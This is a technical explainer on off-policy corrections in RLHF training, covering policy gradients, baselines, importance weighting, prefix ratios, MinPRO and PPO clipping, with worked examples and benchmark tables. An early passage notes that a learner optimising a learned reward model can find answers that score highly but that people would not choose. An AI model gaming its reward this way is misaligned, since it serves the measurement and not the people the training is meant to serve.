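# Off-policy corrections and auxiliary losses in reinforcement learning from human feedback

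## How RLHF updates a model, and why its data are often off-policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on its own answers. People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and ChatGPT made the method widely known later that year.

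Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a "policy", a rule for choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The basic update is exactly correct only when the answers come from the policy being trained, in which case the data are called on-policy. In practice the answers usually come from a slightly different policy, mostly for reasons of speed, which makes the data off-policy. Practitioners correct for the difference by reweighting or discarding some of the data. They also add auxiliary losses, which are extra terms in the training objective besides the one that raises reward.

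### The training loop

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that most later work starts from. Contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt in a set of about 33,000. On these rankings the team trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss was

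$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on this loss makes the difference between two scores an estimate of the log odds that a person prefers one answer to the other.

The reinforcement learning then runs in a loop. The system draws a batch of prompts, and inference software samples an answer to each, token by token. Each sampled answer is called a rollout. The reward model scores each finished rollout. Training software uses the scores to update the weights, then sends the new weights to the inference software for the next batch. The model being trained is the learner policy, $\pi$, and the distribution that generated the rollouts is the behaviour policy, $\mu$. In the textbook version of the loop, $\pi$ and $\mu$ are the same.

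The reward in this loop is only an estimate of what people want. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into groups, reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of the groups they were trained on and 69.6% accurate for a held-out group. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better. Still, a learner that optimises this estimate for long enough can find answers that score well but nobody would choose.

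Much recent work uses verifiable rewards, which replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing the final number in a solution with the known answer or running code against tests. A common small example is Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, points out that the same policy gradient algorithms work in both cases, with only the source of the reward changing. Lambert adds that a penalty for moving away from the starting model is critical with a learned reward model, but that developers often weaken or drop it with verifiable rewards, because a correct check leaves less to exploit. A result about stale rollouts on mathematics problems may therefore well carry over to human preferences, where the gradient has the same form, but it is much less safe to carry over a result that some safeguard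 against a faulty reward is unnecessary.

### The policy gradient and REINFORCE

A language model gives a whole answer $y$ the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The aim is to maximise the average reward $J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]$ over prompts. The difficulty is that changing the weights $\theta$ changes which answers appear, and nobody can list every possible answer. A standard identity gets around this. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, one can replace $\nabla\pi$ with $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

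$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so we can estimate it from a sample of rollouts. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the sum over tokens of $\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. Each term is the token's score, the direction in weight space that makes the token more probable.

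*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the family of algorithms that use this estimate and named them REINFORCE. For a language model, the algorithm samples some rollouts, multiplies the summed token scores of each by its reward, averages the results, and takes a step in that direction. The code doesn't need the factor $\pi(y\mid x)$ from the derivation, because probable rollouts already appear more often in the sample. This works only if the sample came from $\pi$.

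On-policy, the score has an average of zero. At any position, with $v$ running over the vocabulary,

$$\sum_v \pi(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)=\sum_v\nabla\pi(v)=\nabla\sum_v\pi(v)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Token probabilities must add up to one, so raising one lowers others, and the updates that raise each token's probability cancel when weighted by how often the token occurs. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) illustrates this with an environment that gives every answer a reward of 1. This reward carries no information, and the expected on-policy update is zero, although a single batch will still move the weights a little by chance.

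It follows that a trainer may subtract a constant $b$, the baseline, from every reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi\big]-b\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\nabla\log\pi\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi\big].$$

Subtracting a baseline leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged but can greatly reduce its variance. Suppose a reward model scores every answer between 10 and 11. Without a baseline, every rollout's update strongly favors its own tokens, and the difference between good and bad answers emerges only after averaging over many rollouts. With a baseline of 10.5, the updates are small and favor answers that score above 10.5 while disfavoring those that score below it. The baseline may depend on the prompt, but it must not depend on the answer whose reward it adjusts. The cancellation also requires tokens sampled from $\pi$. If they are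 sampled from $\mu$, the sum above has $\mu(v)$ in place of the first $\pi(v)$ and generally no longer vanishes.

### Choosing the baseline

The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, an estimate of how much better a rollout was than expected. RLHF mostly uses three ways of computing the baseline, two of which need only multiple rollouts for the same prompt.

The leave-one-out baseline for rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ is the average reward of the other rollouts:

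$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j).$$

Because $b_i$ leaves out rollout $i$'s own reward, it meets the independence condition exactly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek, breaks the condition by using the average reward over the whole group, including rollout $i$, but this is harmless. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean gives the leave-one-out estimate multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, a fixed factor that adjusting the learning rate can offset. For example, if one of four rollouts is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, leave-one-out gives advantages of 1 for the correct rollout and −1/3 for each of the others. Subtracting the group mean gives 0.75 and −0.25, three quarters of those values.

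GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which changes the balance between prompts. In the example the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of 1.73. If two of the four had been correct, each correct rollout would have gotten an advantage of 1. Prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves therefore get more weight per rollout. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sees a drawback in this too, because hard prompts on which only one sample succeeds may hold some of the most valuable signal, and removing the division reduces their weight. When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

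Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, instead uses a learned value function, which is another network that predicts the finished answer's reward from the prompt and the answer so far. If $V(s)$ is the expected reward from a partial answer $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after adding token $a$ to it, then the token's advantage is $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Group baselines give every token in a rollout the same advantage, whereas a value function can in principle identify the token at which a sound argument went wrong. However, it requires storing another large network and training it with its own loss, and Han and Hu note that values for partial answers are often difficult to estimate in language models. Ouyang and colleagues used a value network of 6 billion parameters, initialized as a copy of the reward model, for learners of every size from 1.3 to 175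 billion parameters.

### Where off-policy data come from

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) define training as fully on-policy when the data always come from the current policy, which allows only one weight update per batch of rollouts. RLHF departed from this at the outset because sampling is slow, which makes it tempting to use each batch for several updates. A model must generate an answer one token at a time, but it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing answer in a single parallel pass.

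InstructGPT's trainers split each batch of 512 rollouts into eight minibatches of 64 and updated the weights after each. The policy lag is the number of updates made between the weights that generated a rollout and the weights that train on it, so it rose from zero for the first minibatch to seven for the last. Making several passes over the same rollouts also creates lag. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used one, two or four passes, depending on the experiment, and reported that more passes typically gave more stable results. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of earlier work on summarisation, lists four updates on each batch of 512. All three projects used human-preference rewards. The first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) relied mainly on verifiable rewards.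 Each sampling phase produced 8,192 rollouts for 16 successive updates, and the lag rose to 15.

A more radical way to save computing time is to generate answers asynchronously, with one set of machines sampling continuously while another trains. If sampling and training take turns, every machine waits for the longest answer in the batch, and answers from reasoning models can run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens. The compute used for reinforcement learning has also grown quickly. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as many as pretraining for Beam, an October 2026 model whose developers sampled over 100 million rollouts.

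The lag in an asynchronous system varies. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes how the learner keeps updating both while a rollout is being generated and while the finished rollout waits to be used for training. Marek and Ryabinin observe that some coding tasks end in minutes and others take hours or days, so one batch can mix rollouts of very different ages. Many systems also load new weights while answers are still being generated. The beginning and end of a single rollout can then come from different versions of the model, in which case no single set of weights would reproduce $\mu$.

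Some trainers deliberately reuse old rollouts, stored in a replay buffer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* cites two methods that do this. ARPO mixes stored samples with fresh ones so that fewer groups have only zero advantages, and RePO picks past outputs by recency and reward. Replay can help the model learn more from each rollout, but older data may come from a $\mu$ that is further from $\pi$, which can make the corrected gradient noisier.

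The remaining cause, training-inference mismatch, operates even when the lag is zero. Inference programs such as vLLM and SGLang are designed for fast generation, while training programs such as Megatron-LM are designed to compute gradients efficiently. The two kinds of program round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so identical weights produce slightly different token probabilities. Engineers can in principle make the programs agree to the last bit, but *Router Drift Control* (2026) notes that this does not address lag from successive updates or asynchronous training. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) likewise treats lag and numerical mismatch as distinct sources that occur together in asynchronous systems. A remedy for one may not fix the other, and their effects are hard to separate in an experiment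 that contains both.

### The importance ratio and the KL divergence

Corrections for off-policy data start from the importance ratio, the learner's probability of what was sampled divided by the behaviour policy's probability of it. For one token and for a whole answer it is

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\prod_t\rho_t .$$

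A ratio above 1 means the learner is now more likely to produce that output than the behaviour policy was. The inference software has to record the probabilities it used while sampling so that the ratio can be computed.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, and each answer is one token long. The behaviour policy that generated the rollouts chose A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The learner now chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1.

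| Token | Behaviour policy $\mu$ | Learner policy $\pi$ | Importance ratio $\pi/\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.125 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Any of the causes above could open such a gap, though rounding differences would rarely make one this wide. To express the gap as a single number, one can use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\sum_v \pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\mu(v)}.$$

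This is the average logarithm of the ratio over tokens drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its value can change if the distributions are swapped. In the example, using natural logarithms, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$ is about 0.037 and $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ is about 0.044.

RLHF measures the learner's distance from two different policies, and the two are easy to confuse because papers describe both as "old". The importance ratio compares the learner with the behaviour policy, which changes with every batch or oftener. The KL penalty compares it with a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. (DeepSeek-R1's developers did replace their reference, once every 400 steps.) The objective that Ouyang and colleagues maximised for InstructGPT has the reference policy in it and not the behaviour policy:

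$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The $\beta$ term, with $\beta = 0.02$, lowers the reward for answers to which the learner assigns a higher probability than the reference policy does, and on average it penalises the KL divergence between them. The $\gamma$ term, with $\gamma = 27.8$, is separate from the reward. It is a supervised loss on text $z$ from GPT-3's training data, meant to preserve abilities that reinforcement learning had eroded. The formula omits the value loss because that loss trains the value network. It also omits any off-policy correction because it defines the objective for answers $y$ sampled from $\pi$. PPO applies the correction when it estimates the gradient from older rollouts, using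 importance ratios and a clipping rule that stops the update for tokens whose ratio has already moved far enough.

### What counts as an improvement

A change to this process can make training more stable, get more from each sample or simplify the system, but improving one of these often makes another worse.

Training is stable if the reward rises and then holds without collapsing, which means falling sharply and not recovering. Researchers judge this from curves of reward against training steps, often plotted beside the KL divergence from the reference policy. A short or mild test can make a method look more stable than it is. On Countdown, with verifiable rewards, Zhang and colleagues ran some comparisons for 300 steps but needed 800 for fully on-policy training, because the collapse came late. Marek and Ryabinin had trouble finding natural set-ups with enough mismatch to separate the strongest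 methods within a modest computing budget. When the reward model is learned, the curve shows only that model's score. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had people compare the final outputs, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

Sample efficiency is the reward, or the accuracy on held-out problems, that a method reaches with a given number of rollouts. An asynchronous system may learn less from each stale rollout and still finish sooner, because its machines spend less time idle. Comparing two methods by rollouts can therefore rank them differently from comparing them by hours, so it matters which measure an experiment uses.

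There is no standard measure of simplicity. The most direct one is the number of large networks a run must keep in memory. PPO with a reward model and a KL penalty needs four: the learner, the reward model, the reference policy and the value network. GRPO removes the value network. With verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, as in the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, only the learner remains. Extra passes through a network to recompute probabilities also count against simplicity, and they lengthen training. Tuning effort is harder to measure, since every added term brings at least one coefficient, such as $\beta$ or $\gamma$, and a value that suits one model or task may not suit the next.

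## Importance weighting: the exact correction and its variance

Importance weighting corrects for off-policy data by giving more weight to rollouts that the learner is more likely to produce than the behaviour policy was, and less weight to those it is less likely to produce. Weighting whole answers gives the right gradient on average, but for long answers the estimate is usually too noisy to use. Most systems instead weight each token separately, which reduces the noise but adds some bias.

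### The exact weight for a whole answer

The policy gradient is an average over answers from the learner, $\pi$. Multiplying and dividing each term by the behaviour policy's probability turns it into an average over answers from $\mu$:

$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\rho(y)\,R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

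Li and Liu (2025) give this derivation in a series of blog posts on why training runs collapse. The estimate on the right is unbiased, so its average over rollouts from $\mu$ equals the true on-policy gradient. This holds for both learned and verifiable rewards, however far apart the two policies are. The weight also restores the cancellation that lets a trainer subtract a baseline, because $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho(y)\nabla\log\pi]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi]=0$. Both results require only that $\mu$ give some probability to every answer that $\pi$ can produce. Inference software that never samples the least likely tokens breaks this condition, because answers containing those tokens never appear in the rollouts and so can't be reweighted.

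Training code must treat the weight $\rho$ as a constant, so trainers stop gradients from flowing through it. Li (2025) explains in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of an open-source training library, that differentiating the product $\rho\log\pi$ in full would add a term $\log\pi\,\nabla\rho$ that isn't part of the policy gradient.

### Why the variance grows with length

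Take the two-token example again, in which the behaviour policy picks A with probability 0.8 and the learner picks it with probability 0.9. The ratios are 1.125 for A and 0.5 for B, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho_t]=0.8(1.125)+0.2(0.5)=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho_t^2]=0.8(1.125)^2+0.2(0.5)^2=1.0625.$$

The variance of a single ratio is only 0.0625. Now suppose an answer consists of 100 such tokens, each drawn independently. The weight of the answer is the product of 100 ratios. Its mean is still 1, but its second moment is $1.0625^{100}$, or about 430. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give the general formula for independent ratios:

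$$\mathrm{Var}_\mu\big(\rho(y)\big)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1+\chi^2_t\big)-1,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\chi^2_t$, the chi-squared divergence at position $t$, is the variance of that token's ratio. Tokens in real text are not independent, so the formula is a guide to the growth and not a forecast for any particular run.

Effective sample size expresses this variance as an equivalent number of on-policy rollouts. Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, a page in another training library's documentation, defines it as a fraction of the batch size, $1/\mathbb{E}[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2]$ for weights $w$, which equals 1 when all weights are the same. In the example, the fraction is 1/430, or 0.23%, so a batch of 512 rollouts, the size used for InstructGPT, is equivalent to about 1.2 on-policy rollouts.

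A real batch can look better than that. A typical rollout in the example has 80 As and 20 Bs and a weight of 0.012. Only about 8% of rollouts, those with at least 86 As, have a weight above 1. Most of the second moment comes from rollouts with 95 or more As, which have weights above 2,000 and occur about once in 50,000. A batch of 512 will almost never contain one, so its estimate will usually be too small. When one does appear, it will dominate the update.

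With a smaller gap between the policies, the same problem appears in longer sequences. If the variance per token is 0.0002, the effective sample size is still 14% at 10,000 tokens, but at 100,000 tokens the second moment is about 500 million. *Stable Asynchrony*, a 2026 conference paper, tested asynchronous training on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use benchmarks, not on human preferences. It found that stale rollouts produced a few very large weights, and that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted the rise in gradient variance.

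### Weighting single tokens

To avoid the product, practical systems usually give each token its own ratio, as *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) describes. The estimate becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t \rho_t\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

In the example, the second moment of each weight is now 1.0625, regardless of the answer's length. The change amounts to redefining what counts as an action. The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* contrasts treating the whole answer as one action with treating each token as a separate action, and attributes much of the confusion in this debate to mixing the two.

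The token ratio corrects for sampling the current token from $\mu$, but not for sampling the prefix or the continuation from $\mu$, and the reward depends on the continuation. Suppose answers are two tokens long and only AA earns a reward of 1. The first token is A in 90% of the learner's answers but only 80% of the rollouts, so the update to the second token is 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of its correct size. After a first A, the learner would generate a second A 90% of the time, but the rollouts contain one only 80% of the time, so the update to the first token is also 89% of its correct size.

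Here every term shrinks by the same factor, so the update still points in the right direction. If some answers beginning with B also earned a reward, the update's direction would be wrong as well as its size. $\mu$ begins with B twice as often as the learner does, so the updates to those answers' second tokens would be twice their correct size.

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) identifies the token-weighted update as the exact gradient of a surrogate objective. This surrogate evaluates the learner's tokens on prefixes from $\mu$ and assumes that $\mu$ will finish the answer. More rollouts reduce the noise in this gradient, but they do not remove the difference between the surrogate and the real objective.

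### How large the error can be

Li and Liu compare the two estimators through their effect on a single training step. They assume that the objective is $L$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move. For a true gradient $g$, an estimate $\hat g$ and a learning rate $\eta$, a standard inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta+\eta\hat g)]-J(\theta)\;\ge\;\eta\,\langle g,\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rangle-\tfrac{1}{2}L\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 .$$

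Bias can shrink the first term on the right, or make it negative so that training moves the wrong way. Variance enlarges the second term, so only a tiny learning rate guarantees progress. With an unbiased estimate and the best $\eta$, the guaranteed gain is $\|g\|^4/(2L\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2)$. If long answers raise $\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2$ by a factor of 430, they cut the guaranteed gain per step by the same factor.

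Li and Liu then bound the bias and variance. Sequence weights have no bias, but their variance is of order $(1+\chi^2_{\max})^T$, where $\chi^2_{\max}$ reflects the largest chi-squared divergence at any token. Token weights have a bias of order $T^2\Delta_{\max}$, where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest divergence between the policies at any token. Li and Liu consider this bias tolerable when the policies differ only because of recent weight updates, which clipping can limit, but not when the gap is large and has several causes, such as differences between training and inference software.

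Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), whose post began the series, have since corrected several derivations in it. A later paper with some of the same authors is therefore the safer source for the $T^2$ term. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, assume a reward between 0 and 1. They measure the gap between policies by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.1 in the two-token example. Let $\varepsilon$ be its largest value at any token. By position $t$, the distributions of prefixes under the two policies differ by at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$. At that position, switching from $\mu$'s token choice to the learner's changes the expected reward by at most $2\varepsilon$. Multiplying the two, with a further factor of 2 from the inequality that combines them, and summing over positions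 gives

$$|\text{error}|\le 4\varepsilon^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1)=2T(T-1)\varepsilon^2\le T(T-1)\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any token and the error is the gap between the surrogate and the true change in expected reward. With 4,096 tokens and $\delta=10^{-4}$, the bound is 1,677. The reward cannot exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds that grow as $T^{1.5}$ or $T$. For the same length and divergence, these come to 35.0 and 8.2, the latter with an added assumption that the divergence summed over the whole answer is only 0.01. Both figures are still above the maximum reward.

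These are worst cases, so they don't show that token weights fail in practice. In one run with verifiable mathematics rewards, Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model stably for 6,000 updates at a policy lag of about four. They used token ratios and a filter that dropped any rollout whose average drift was too large.

### The first-order argument and its test

Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, offer a more favourable account of token weights. The authors, from Alibaba's Qwen team, describe the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one. To see what this means, write each token ratio as $1+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is now that token's deviation from 1. The weight of the whole answer is then

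$$\rho(y)=\prod_t(1+\delta_t)=1+\sum_t\delta_t+\sum_{s<t}\delta_s\delta_t+\cdots$$

Keeping only $1+\sum_t\delta_t$ and taking the gradient gives the token-weighted update. This omits the products of deviations, which are negligible if the deviations are small enough, but how small they must be depends on the number of products. The number of pairs grows quadratically with answer length, as in the bounds, and reaches about 8.4 million for an answer of 4,096 tokens.

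Zheng and colleagues state the condition in terms of gradients: the token-level and sequence-level gradients are equal when $\pi=\mu$ and stay close while the policies do. They split each ratio to show what can drive the policies apart:

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}{\mu}\times\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that generated the rollouts, as evaluated by the training software. Training-inference mismatch moves $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}/\mu$ away from 1, and policy lag does the same to $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The approximation needs both to stay small.

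However, all the ratios are 1 when $\pi=\mu$, so an update with no weights also matches the exact gradient. The case for the ratio therefore depends on what happens when the policies differ, which the team tested on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. In such a model, a router sends each token through a small subset of the network, and a slight numerical difference can change which subset it picks. To widen the mismatch, the team ran inference at 8-bit precision and training at 16-bit. They trained on 4,096 mathematics problems with a verifiable reward of 0 or 1 and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Their algorithm was REINFORCE with token ratios capped at 5, a group-mean baseline and PPO-style clipping.

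With one update per batch of 1,024 rollouts, there was no policy lag, so the ratio corrected only for mismatch. The version with the ratio was the most stable and scored highest on 90 competition problems. Without the ratio, training quickly collapsed. Dividing each rollout's loss by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the scores. The team then made two, four or eight updates per batch. With two or four updates, runs collapsed early unless they used both clipping and routing replay, which makes the learner reuse recorded router choices. Stable runs reached similar peak scores with and without lag.

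These experiments support using the token ratio rather than no ratio when the mismatch is large. They did not include a run with exact sequence weights, so they cannot show how much the approximation hurts training. They also do not show that training would collapse without the ratio if the training and inference software agreed more closely.

### Correcting for the prefix

The cumulative prefix ratio is a compromise between the two, which weights token $t$ by the product of ratios up to and including its own:

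$$\rho_{1:t}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\rho_i .$$

Zhang, Ye and colleagues prove that this weight gives an unbiased gradient and has lower variance than the full sequence ratio whenever the policies differ later in the answer. The later ratios average 1 given the prefix, so including them adds variance without changing the expected gradient. When the two policies are nearly identical, the variance of the full weight is about $T/t$ times that of the prefix weight, so the reduction is greatest for early tokens. The prefix weight's variance still grows exponentially with $t$.

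The proof requires an advantage that depends only on the prefix and the current token and measures how well the *learner* would do from there. In practice, trainers use the reward of the finished answer, whose remaining tokens were sampled from $\mu$. In the AA example, the prefix ratio restores the second token's update to its full size but leaves the first token's at 89%. With a single reward at the end, only the full sequence ratio gives a complete correction.

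Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested the prefix ratio on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, where the model could run Python code. On a 14-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 58.8% on four competition benchmarks. GRPO, which uses token ratios, averaged 54.6%, and GSPO, which gives every token the geometric mean of the answer's token ratios, averaged 55.5%. Most of the gain seems to have come from the clipping rule, which allowed a wider range of ratios at later positions, because the prefix ratio with a fixed range scored 55.7%, only 0.2 points above GSPO.

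Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, also derive the prefix ratio but consider it too unstable to use directly. Their objective, MinPRO (Minimum Prefix Ratio), replaces the product of the earlier ratios with the smallest of them:

$$w_t=\rho_t\cdot\min_{i<t}\rho_i .$$

MinPRO caps this weight at 5 and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. A very small ratio earlier in the answer means the learner would probably not have generated that prefix, so MinPRO gives less weight to later tokens. In the two-token example, once the first B appears, the minimum is 0.5 for the rest of the answer. A later A has a weight of about 0.56, whereas the exact prefix ratio may already have fallen to 0.01. The weight is biased, but a long answer cannot make it explode or vanish through repeated multiplication.

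Lei and colleagues trained on 17,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. They made 16 updates per batch and held each batch in a buffer for $n$ batches before using it. The lag was therefore 32 to 47 updates for $n=2$ and 64 to 79 for $n=4$. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter model. CISPO is the closest comparison for MinPRO, because it uses the token ratio alone with the same cap. M2PO is a clipping method designed for large lag.

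| Method | Lag 0–15 | Lag 32–47 | Lag 64–79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

The methods differ little at low lag. At a lag of 32 to 47 updates, MinPRO scores 13 points higher than GRPO, but CISPO, which uses no information about the prefix, gains 10.4 of those points. The prefix minimum adds the other 2.6, and it adds 1.7 over CISPO at the next lag tested. MinPRO still averaged 57.2 at a lag of 256 to 271 updates. Lei and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best benchmark average from each run, so a run could have collapsed later without lowering its score. The training curves are better evidence of stability, and they also show MinPRO keeping a higher and steadier reward than the other methods, including on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts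 model.

Lei and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the ratios at a lag of 64 to 79. The geometric mean scored 57.3 and the arithmetic mean 54.0. The cumulative product is the theoretically correct prefix weight except for the cap, but it scored lowest, at 52.7. That was almost four points below CISPO, which ignores the prefix.

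## Clipping, truncating and masking importance ratios

Even with token-level weights, a single token can have an extreme ratio, so practical systems add a rule for ratios that are too far from 1. Clipping removes a token's gradient once its ratio has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. Truncation caps the weight but keeps the token, and masking drops the token or the whole answer. All three make training more stable but discard some of the learning signal in the rollouts.

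### PPO's clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO so that a trainer could make several updates on the same data. Its ratio compares the learner with $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy as it stood before the current round of updates. If the training and inference software agree, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the behaviour policy, and the ratio is the token ratio $\rho_t$. For a token with advantage $A_t$, PPO maximises

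$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where "clip" returns $\rho_t$ if it lies between the two limits and the nearer limit if it doesn't. Since $\nabla\rho_t=\rho_t\nabla\log\pi$, the unclipped term has the gradient $\rho_tA_t\nabla\log\pi$, which is the token-weighted update. Outside the limits the clipped term is constant and has no gradient. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and advantages of 1 and −1, the cases work out as follows.

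| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 (clipped) | 0 |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 (unclipped) | $-1.3\,\nabla\log\pi$ |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 (unclipped) | $0.7\,\nabla\log\pi$ |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 (clipped) | 0 |

The gradient vanishes when a good token has already become 30% more probable, or a bad token 30% less probable. The learner has moved the right way, and PPO does not push it further on the same data. If a bad token has a ratio of 1.3, or a good one has a ratio of 0.7, the learner has moved the wrong way, usually as a side effect of updates to other tokens. PPO keeps the gradient in this case because it would push the ratio back towards 1.

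Clipping does not guarantee that a token's ratio stays within the clipping range. A clipped token contributes no gradient, so it neither moves its ratio further out of range nor brings it back, and updates from other tokens can still move the ratio further out. Clipping also sets no upper bound on the weight of a token with negative advantage, so a ratio of 10 makes that token's gradient ten times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1. On the first update of each round, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

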